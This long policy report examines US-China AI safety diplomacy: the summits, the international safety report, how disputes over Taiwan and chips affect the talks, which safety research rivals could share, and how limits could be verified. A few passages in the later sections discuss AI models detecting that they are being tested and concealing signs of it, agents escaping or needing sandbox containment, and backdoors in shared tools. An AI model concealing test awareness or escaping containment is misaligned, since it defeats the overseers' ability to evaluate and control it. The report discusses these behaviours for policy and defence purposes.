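The gaps between summits are also getting longer. About six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, nine between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi, and sixteen will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, AI agents' capacity for software tasks will grow roughly five- to sixteenfold in those sixteen months. Between summits, governments can also meet at other gatherings, such as those the UN held in Geneva and China held in Shanghai in July 2026.

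### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The summits' most substantial product is a review of the science on what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the review, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it (UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023)). An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before Paris, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi.

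Governments have a say in the report but cannot veto it. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists review early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Panel members give technical feedback, which the writers use where they think it appropriate. Bengio has final responsibility. The writers can also record dissenting views where experts cannot agree, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

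At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a single reluctant country can hold up a sentence for hours. Bengio's writers avoid that process and can publish faster. But no government has approved any of their text, so governments would find it easier to disown later than a text they had approved line by line.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) makes no policy recommendations, so a government can nominate an adviser without accepting any rule. This should make it easy for rivals to take part, and for two years it did. The United States and China both had people on the panel for the interim version and for the January 2025 edition, which lists Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

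The United States is missing from the panel of the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has 29 countries instead of 30. American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. They gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether they objected to the contents or were pulling back from international projects in general. A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* still reported 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), so the change seems to have come in the last few months before publication.

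China stayed on the panel, but this does not mean that Beijing endorses the findings, since the nominees advise only on technical points. Chinese companies have become less involved. Zhipu was among the industry reviewers of the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company is on the 2026 list.

AI development has repeatedly outpaced the report the summits commissioned. Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any before. Bengio had to add a note to the front. The team then published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. While the summits were broadening away from safety, the second full edition focused more closely on it, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI.

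### Promises that outsiders can check

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and a visible result. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, while 12 of the other 17 companies had kept the promise. That is a fair result for a pledge with no penalty, but the only summit commitment to cover companies from both countries had produced no frameworks from the Chinese companies.

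Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers accept may be natural in such a young field. They also found the wording so vague that a reader often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that promises to stop when a risk becomes "intolerable" also decides what that means, and can change the definition when a rival releases something better.

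A clear framework is of little use if the company ignores it, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviewers with access to the company, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* A company that breaks its own rules may therefore now be breaking the law.

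Governments were more careful with their own promises. After the Seoul summit, the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" on risk. In their joint statement, however, ministers only planned to work on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement has no such thresholds, and six of the 27 countries that had backed the idea, including the United States and Britain, did not sign it. Nobody can say that the governments broke a commitment, because they had stated only an ambition.

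The summits did better with tasks assigned to someone in particular. Britain promised a scientific report before the next summit, and an interim version appeared. Governments promised nothing so definite in New Delhi. Companies there made two further voluntary pledges, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). These pledges may be useful, but neither limits what a company may build.

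### Attendance without agreement

On one reading, the summits lost their purpose when they broadened, and the later declarations support this because each contains less about severe risks than the ministers' text from Seoul. But the G7 also changed course. According to Lawfare, its leaders scaled back their safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity. After January 2025, a summit devoted to safety might not have attracted any senior American. Broadening the agenda may have been necessary to keep the United States involved, and perhaps many developing countries as well.

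Defenders of the broader summits can point out that the United States and China attended all four, and that the summits produced a report and a network of safety institutes. The report gives officials in any country a common starting point. But neither the network nor the report's panel now brings the two rivals together. The network began with the United States but without China, and the United States is no longer on the panel, which does include China.

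There is little sign that attending the same summits led to anything between the United States and China. Biden and Xi called for official AI talks when they met in Woodside two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The summit may have helped put the subject on their agenda, but the two governments were already preparing the Woodside meeting while ministers were at Bletchley. The talks that resumed in 2026 grew out of trade negotiations. In Paris, Vance used his speech to warn other countries against working with authoritarian governments. Private conversations may have gone better than the speeches, but neither government has said that one produced a result.

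Summits give both powers a reason to send someone, and China's attendance at Bletchley probably made it easier to include a Chinese scientist in the report. But summits have not brought the two governments closer on safety. Both signed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, but by 2026 they could sign a shared statement only after that warning had been removed.

Summits have been more useful as deadlines than as a way to bring rival governments closer. Twelve companies published frameworks after promising to do so by a particular summit, and Bengio's team has timed each main edition of its report for the next one. The Swiss hosts could use Geneva the same way, for instance by asking companies that still have not published a framework to do so by June 2027, and governments that made plans in Seoul for risk thresholds to bring a draft. Washington and Beijing would not have to agree first,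 and anyone could check the results on the opening day.

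## Whether safety talks can be kept apart from chips, Taiwan and domestic politics

Washington and Beijing can each make official AI safety talks conditional on unrelated issues, a practice diplomats call linkage. This makes the talks more vulnerable to a dispute over Taiwan than a company's safety framework, which the company can publish whatever happens there.

A government can use linkage to protest, by suspending talks, or to bargain, by offering talks in return for something else. Suspension is tempting because it gets the other side's attention without disrupting trade or industry, and the government that walks out loses only what it expected to gain from the talks. Losing an incident channel that has never carried a message makes almost no difference on an ordinary day, but it could matter a great deal during an incident. Governments tend to break off contact when relations are bad,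 which is also when they are most likely to misread an accident.

### Two suspensions over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China, which claims the island, held large military exercises around it. On 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in five areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. The two countries resumed these contacts at very different speeds.

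| Contact | Resumed |
|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | January 2024 |
| Meetings on military safety at sea | April 2024 |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 |

The gap mattered within six months. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington also tied talks to other disputes. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed a trip to Beijing the day before because of the balloon, and he did not go until June.

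The second suspension involved a subject much closer to AI safety. American and Chinese officials had discussed nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, for the first time in years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it had stopped discussing another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. No second round took place before the Biden administration ended.

Yet Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons and AI only four months later. Leaders can evidently reach an understanding on a subject that their officials are not allowed to discuss. This is of limited help, because most safety work is routine. After two presidents endorse human control, for example, officials still have to work out which systems the promise covers.

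More recent events are somewhat encouraging. In December 2025, Washington announced a record arms package for Taiwan, worth about $11 billion. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and more military exercises, but Trump still visited Beijing the following May, and the visit led to the agreement on an AI dialogue. Beijing was therefore willing to start AI talks after a dispute over Taiwan, but there were no official talks to suspend in December, so it is still unknown whether Beijing would continue them during one.

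### Why chips keep coming up

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, servers that contain them and much of the equipment for making them. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The United States has loosened them at times and now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best chip. Stan reports that about ten Chinese companies got clearance to buy up to 75,000 H200s each.

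Developers need large numbers of chips to train and run frontier models, so Beijing sees chip export controls as Washington's main policy on Chinese AI. To Beijing, a dialogue on managing AI looks incomplete if it leaves them out. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should play to their strengths and not guard against each other, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026).

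American officials gave two reasons for keeping chips out of that month's talks. Jamieson Greer called the best chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said three weeks earlier that there was no longer any need to discuss easing the controls, because Trump had offered China some chips and China had not bought them, according to the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

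Lutnick had a point, since Stan found that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed H200s in September. China is trying to build its own chip industry and does not want its companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Its real demands are probably better chips, chip-making equipment, and an end to being treated as a threat. Each would be a far bigger concession for Washington than a batch of H200s, so a trade of chips for safety promises is unlikely even if both sides wanted one.

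Leaving chips off the agenda stops officials from making that trade, but it does not stop either government from acting on chips between meetings.

### The remote-access rule

On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new limits on China's use of American chips in other countries. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers that cannot import chips from renting time on them in countries such as Malaysia. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

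Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, or roughly 760 H200s. One approved Chinese company may buy about a hundred times that many directly. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

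Beijing objected within two days of the announcement. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue.

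This was a fair test of whether AI diplomacy could survive a dispute over chips, and the diplomacy between the leaders did. Xi met Trump at the airport, and the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Ng reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Chips probably came up in the meeting, because Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

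The working-level talks are harder to judge. There is no public record of a separate November round of the dialogue. Beijing may have let it lapse because of the rule, but the officials involved were also busy preparing a summit, and neither government has given a reason. China also had stronger ways to retaliate. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. Letting the ban resume would have hurt American manufacturers much more than missing an AI meeting.

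### Copying by asking questions

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

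Anthropic argues that distillation of this kind is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copy can pick up a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, but the company would also benefit from stopping a cheaper competitor. Such distillation breaks the terms of service, but whether it violates copyright law is much less clear. Many writers and artists likewise complain that American companies trained models on their work without permission.

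The dispute complicates one of the more useful proposals for the talks, which is for laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. An American company uses the same logs to detect Chinese hackers and Chinese competitors distilling its models, and some of the laboratories that would receive its warnings are ones it accuses of distillation. Officials could reduce the problem by limiting "misuse" in the safety talks to attacks on third parties, such as hospitals or power grids, and leaving distillation to the trade negotiators.

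### Pressure on the American side

Congress and the chip industry push the administration in opposite directions. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference on the meeting. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing the president over his dealings with Xi. Meanwhile, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the annual defence bill's limits on chip sales to China. Congress was still considering stricter controls in early December.

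One proposal in that bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with foreign arms sales. This might help the safety talks, because Chinese negotiators would gain less by withholding cooperation on safety if the president could not promise chips in return without Congress. But Beijing would also take the law as further proof that Washington wants to contain it.

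The administration is divided as well. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China get advanced chips. *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Bessent said four departments and agencies, including his own, had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that Lutnick's Commerce Department "has the pen". *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* (Catalini and Rugaber) called this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member. A week later Bessent played down the disagreement.

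Two days after that rebuke, BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule in a Commerce Department press release, which said, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce may have been distancing itself from a rule it had not wanted. The Treasury, which leads the safety talks with China, also wrote the chip rule that China calls coercion.

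The feud could affect the safety talks directly. If Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, he needs the experts at CAISI, the government's main centre for testing frontier models, which is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department.

The split seems to give Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials see divisions in the administration as one cause of the latest curbs. She thought Xi's team now had to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier part of Trump's team before the Miami summit. If she is right, the AI talks depend heavily on a few people keeping their jobs and the president's favour.

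### Control and status in Beijing

China's leaders face less open opposition, but they have their own constraints. Chinese companies must register their public AI services with the state, so an accident with one of those services would reflect on the regulator that let it operate. Washington can blame the company when an American model escapes, but a Chinese official who reported a similar escape to the United States would be admitting that the government's own supervision had failed. The official would surely want approval from above first, and it might not come until the incident was over.

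Beijing also wants the talks to show that it is Washington's equal. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from the September summit, begins with a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The AI dialogue and incident channel come seventh, between cooperation on illegal drugs and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The order may not reflect importance, but China wants the other items to work on the terms set out in the first.

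If American officials arrived with a finished list of incidents and asked China to sign it, China might reject it, however sensible, because Americans wrote it. Reciprocity would also mean both sides admitting to failures equally, and most of the incidents made public so far have involved American models. China can therefore spend many meetings asking the questions, which is comfortable for Beijing but would soon annoy Congress.

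### "SI" and "AI"

The White House says that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry attributed the choice to America alone, saying that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed, which avoided an argument without conceding.

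The disagreement matters for status because neither government wants to appear to have adopted the other's term. The two names could also lead to disputes about scope, although American usage is broad for now. The BIS announcement calls ordinary data-centre hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", so Washington would find it hard to argue that an ordinary coding agent falls outside the term.

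Governments can tolerate a difference in wording between two versions of an agreement for a long time. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 1979, Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses a word closer to "recognises". The two governments have argued about the difference ever since, but they have also kept embassies in each other's capitals.

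An incident line leaves less room for that sort of ambiguity, because the person who answers it at night needs to know whether to wake a minister. A shared list of examples would solve this even without an agreed name, since each side could file the same event under its own term.

### The trade channel as host

The September agreement came through economic officials, and there are good reasons for them to host the talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng can reach their presidents, and they meet often because of recurring deadlines on tariffs and export licences. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's steps were important because they set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

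August 2022 gives another reason to hold AI talks within the trade channel. China suspended talks on climate, drugs and military safety, which Washington wanted at least as much as Beijing did, but it did not suspend trade talks. Trade officials also kept meeting in 2025, when tariffs on both sides passed 100%. Both governments need trade talks for their own economies, which makes those talks a poor target for symbolic protest, and AI talks held within them may get some of the same protection.

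The drawback is that the AI talks are now tied to the tariff truce. The truce was due to end on 10 November, Stanciuc reported, and Bessent and He extended it to 10 January 2027. Whoever prepares the next AI exchange will probably be negotiating another extension at the same time. If they ran out of time, they could drop AI from the agenda without suspending anything, and nobody outside would know why.

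Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that AI talks in their own channel had a 20% chance each year of breaking down over Taiwan and a separate 20% chance of breaking down over chips. They would have a 64% chance of lasting the year (0.8 × 0.8). Moving them into the trade channel might cut the Taiwan risk to 5% but add a 20% risk from tariffs, which would lower the chance to 61% (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the tariff risk were only 10%, the chance would be 68%. The trade channel is therefore a reasonable place for AI talks if its officials can keep them going during a tariff dispute, and slightly worse than a separate channel if they can't.

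Staffing is the bigger weakness, since Treasury officials know about sanctions and banks rather than how to test AI models. The armed forces talk separately, and Xinhua's list mentions their planned memorandum on crisis communications only after the eight numbered results, under "in addition". If an AI agent broke into a Chinese port used by both merchant ships and the navy, a warning might go to the commerce ministry while naval officers phoned the Pentagon, and neither pair would necessarily know what the other had said.

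Bessent and He Lifeng could stay in charge of the talks while a technical group from CAISI, its Chinese counterparts and both defence ministries did the work under them. The talks would keep their access to the presidents and depend less on the trade calendar, because the technical group could meet even during a trade dispute.

### What kept American-Soviet talks going

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while arming opposite sides in several wars. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Some Soviet leaders wanted to cancel the visit, but Leonid Brezhnev went ahead with it. On 26 May the two men signed the first agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

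Linkage helped here because cancelling the summit would have put Brezhnev's other aims at risk. He wanted more trade, recognition as an equal, and West Germany's approval of a treaty that accepted Europe's post-war borders. A broad relationship gives a government more reasons to break off talks, but also more to lose if it does.

Conflicts between the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes disrupted arms control. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) by more than a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its vote on the SALT II treaty. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides broadly kept to its limits for several years. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles when American missiles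 began to arrive in West Germany. Talks resumed in March 1985.

A less famous agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in May 1972 to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, had a better record. Under it, naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints about near-collisions and mock attacks. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. They got little publicity, so cancelling one would have been a weak protest, and neither navy wanted to lose ships.

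| What helped | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with a stake in success | Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted agreements to sign | Present: Trump and Xi have met three times this year |
| Something to lose by stopping | Costly arsenals that both wanted to limit, and trade | Present for trade, weak for AI, where no exchange is known to be operating |
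| A standing body with its own calendar | A commission on treaty compliance, from late 1972, and yearly naval meetings | Not visible |
| Technical and military staff | Long-serving delegations and naval officers | Not visible in the AI dialogue |

The AI talks now depend mostly on the goodwill of two men. Trump said as much in Shenzhen when he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The US-Soviet arms talks, by contrast, had delegations, a commission and a body of agreed text by the time Nixon resigned in August 1974, two years after his trip to Moscow. That November his successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok and settled the outline of the next agreement.

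## Whether rivals can share safety knowledge without helping each other compete

If the United States and China appoint technical staff to their AI talks, the staff will have to decide what they can tell each other. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models, but good testing methods can also help a competitor build better models. Frank discussions may also reveal how a developer works or where its defences are weak.

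RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways safety work can help the country that receives it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to make the model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it more useful or more loyal to Communist Party ideology. Hacking tasks that test whether a model is dangerous can also be used to train a model to hack better. Researchers who study models' inner workings for safety have occasionally found ways to build more efficient models, which would especially help Chinese developers short of chips.

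Even a method that only improves safety can change how the recipient behaves. RAND compares such methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. Suppose a Chinese military planning model makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, and an American technique cuts that to once in 5,000. If the Chinese military then trusts the model enough to use it ten times as often, the number of serious mistakes will double.

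RAND therefore prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. It accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. The case that China would discover the methods anyway has become stronger since January 2025. Chinese models have moved closer to American ones, and the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI, reported in Jewish World Review. American engineers might now learn something from an exchange too.

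### Judging cooperation subject by subject

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess each area of research separately. They ask whether working on it with a rival could:

- advance the most capable AI anywhere, including its dangerous abilities
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose sensitive information about other strategic technology
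- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

A discovery that both rivals use equally would leave the gap between them unchanged but could still make AI more dangerous. A country that shares a method only it knows may lose some of its advantage, even if the most advanced models get no better.

The table summarises how the paper applies these questions to four areas.

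| Area | More capable AI | Advantage to a rival | Sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely in most cases | Small if both sides already know the facts they are checking | May include details of chips or data-centre security | Hidden flaws that let a cheat pass |
| Protocols and best practices | Little risk | Minimal where both sides have the same knowledge | Avoidable by choice of topic | No access to systems, but states can bend standards to suit themselves |
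| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because most tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | May include details of national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluation methods | Unlikely, except indirectly | Real for methods that draw out a model's best performance | High for subjects such as cyber attacks | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

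Bucknall and colleagues think the most suitable areas for cooperation are research on verification and shared protocols. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder, but do not rule them out. Free testing software, for example, carries little risk, while a jointly owned computing cluster could help either country train a dangerous model.

Working together on verification carries relatively little risk of helping a rival compete, because it usually means confirming a claim rather than discovering something new. Checking that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than finding out what data the developer used. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified cameras limited to an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors in the checking tools, the two countries could develop them in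 public and pay anyone who found a flaw.

This finding is about designing verification methods together. Using them is riskier, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weaknesses.

Protocols do well because they mostly record what everyone already knows, which also limits their value. The paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas, so an area can look suitable partly because cooperating on it involves sharing little of importance. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation. Researchers at Chinese institutions might worry more that joint work on tracking chips would help Washington enforce its export controls.

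In 2026 Casper and Mindermann cited the paper in support of sharing safety research, noting that Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for sales. Their priorities include tests for cyber and biological misuse, even though the earlier paper rated evaluations as harder to share. Mindermann worked on both texts, so the second is not an independent reply to the first. The aviation comparison also slightly overstates the case, since Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries.

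### When the United States helped rivals secure nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s and shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this and later cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

The American and Soviet governments both wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch. Bucknall and colleagues summarise Ding as finding that the simplicity of the early locks also mattered, because they could be explained without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A Soviet engineer who understood the idea of a coded switch could build a Soviet version without knowing how an American warhead was designed.

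Later locks sat deep inside the warhead, so it was harder to explain how they worked without also explaining the warhead. The United States did not share them with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with simpler measures such as fences and detection equipment. RAND adds that American experts had little history of working with their counterparts in either country. Officials also feared that if Pakistan trusted the locks, it would take more risk by keeping its weapons at higher readiness.

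Relationships between American and Russian experts made more complicated work possible. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material.

Such relations can also fade. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, says their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

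Some AI safety methods are easier to separate from the model than others. A procedure for shutting down a runaway agent is like an early nuclear lock, because another developer can copy it without knowing how the agent works. A new way of training a model to be honest is more like a later lock, because explaining it reveals part of how the model is trained. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Making an AI model more reliable therefore wins customers, which making a warhead safer does not.

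### Four subjects for technical talks

Some evaluation methods are safer for rivals to share than others. Officials could safely discuss how to keep test questions out of a model's training data, where they would inflate its score. Both countries would gain about equally, because neither wants to rely on a false result. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, is more sensitive. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. If officials shared a new technique of this kind, the country that is behind in AI would gain more.

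Published work covers most of the basics of evaluation, and government bodies in Britain and Singapore have developed testing software that others can use. Officials could learn more if both countries ran the same public test on the same open model. If the scores differed, the two teams could find out why without discussing a secret model.

The two countries could also discuss how to tell when a model has detected that it is being tested. They would disclose the signs their testers look for, such as a remark about the test in the model's written reasoning, and perhaps cases in which testers missed those signs. Both countries would gain from spotting such models, but a developer that knew the signs could train its model to hide them without making it safer. The countries would do better to discuss types of evidence and keep their newest detection methods private.

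Published research shows that models can recognise tests but does not solve the problem, which remains one of Casper and Mindermann's priorities. The two countries therefore still have something worth exchanging. Sheehan also wants them to discuss how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can contain such models, according to China Daily. An account of how a sandbox failed would be useful to both countries once its owner had repaired it.

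If the United States and China shared descriptions of past incidents, each would learn what a system did, when people noticed and what stopped it. The descriptions could also expose weak points that the victim has not yet fixed. China would probably learn more at first, because most of the public cases involve American models. But the United States could learn from China's experience of collecting incident reports. All three of China's AI regulations that RAND examined in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

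Public information is enough for a first discussion of incidents. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS argues for cooperation by citing the Hugging Face attack, in which an open model from Z.ai (Zhipu's current name abroad) helped contain an American agent. Later discussions would need more than public information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies have kept quiet.

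Tests for biological misuse are the hardest of the four to share, even though Asia Society suggested starting with such risks. Both governments have an interest in stopping biological weapons, but sharing the tests is still risky. Detailed questions show what the testers think an attacker would need to know, and the answers show which models could help. A leak could benefit a terrorist group more than either government.

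The two countries could discuss how to design the tests without sharing their content. An uplift study, for example, compares people who attempt a task with a model's help to people who attempt it without. Officials could discuss how many participants such a study needs and how large an improvement should worry a government, while each country wrote its own questions and ran its own tests. Both would gain a better idea of when to hold back a model. Published work already describes the general method, so the first meetings would need no secret material. The two governments would still have to agree on what level of risk is unacceptable.

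### Why limits need checking

An exchange of methods needs little verification because the recipient can try the method out. If a Chinese team describes a test that doesn't work, American testers lose a few days. A promise not to train a more powerful model needs more, because a country that keeps it gives something up and depends on its rival doing the same, which it can't directly observe.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable, but either could carry on in secret. Inspections deter cheating only if they uncover it while the other country still has time to respond. Gan calls this time the response window.

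That window shrinks even while both countries obey the agreement. They keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that decides to cheat later has more computing power to do it. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need 5.7 months. As the window shrinks, the agreement requires more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

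| Assumption | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched safety research, with verification | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible from the start |

These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But they suggest that safety research could help sustain a later agreement, because it raises the value of cooperating and makes cheating less attractive.

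The model accounts only for the resources that monitoring uses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can show that a data centre is not training a forbidden AI model may also learn how to sabotage the data centre. Gan acknowledges this risk but leaves it out of the model, so a real agreement could be harder to sustain than the example implies.

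### Checking a promise without seeing the model

Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts have no comparable way to detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

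Many proposals begin with chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight of them and identify three tasks: monitoring chips in known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two technically feasible today. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could shut down a known data centre if other controls failed. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which could well prevent such a system from starting.

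Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find more, but small sites look much like ordinary buildings.

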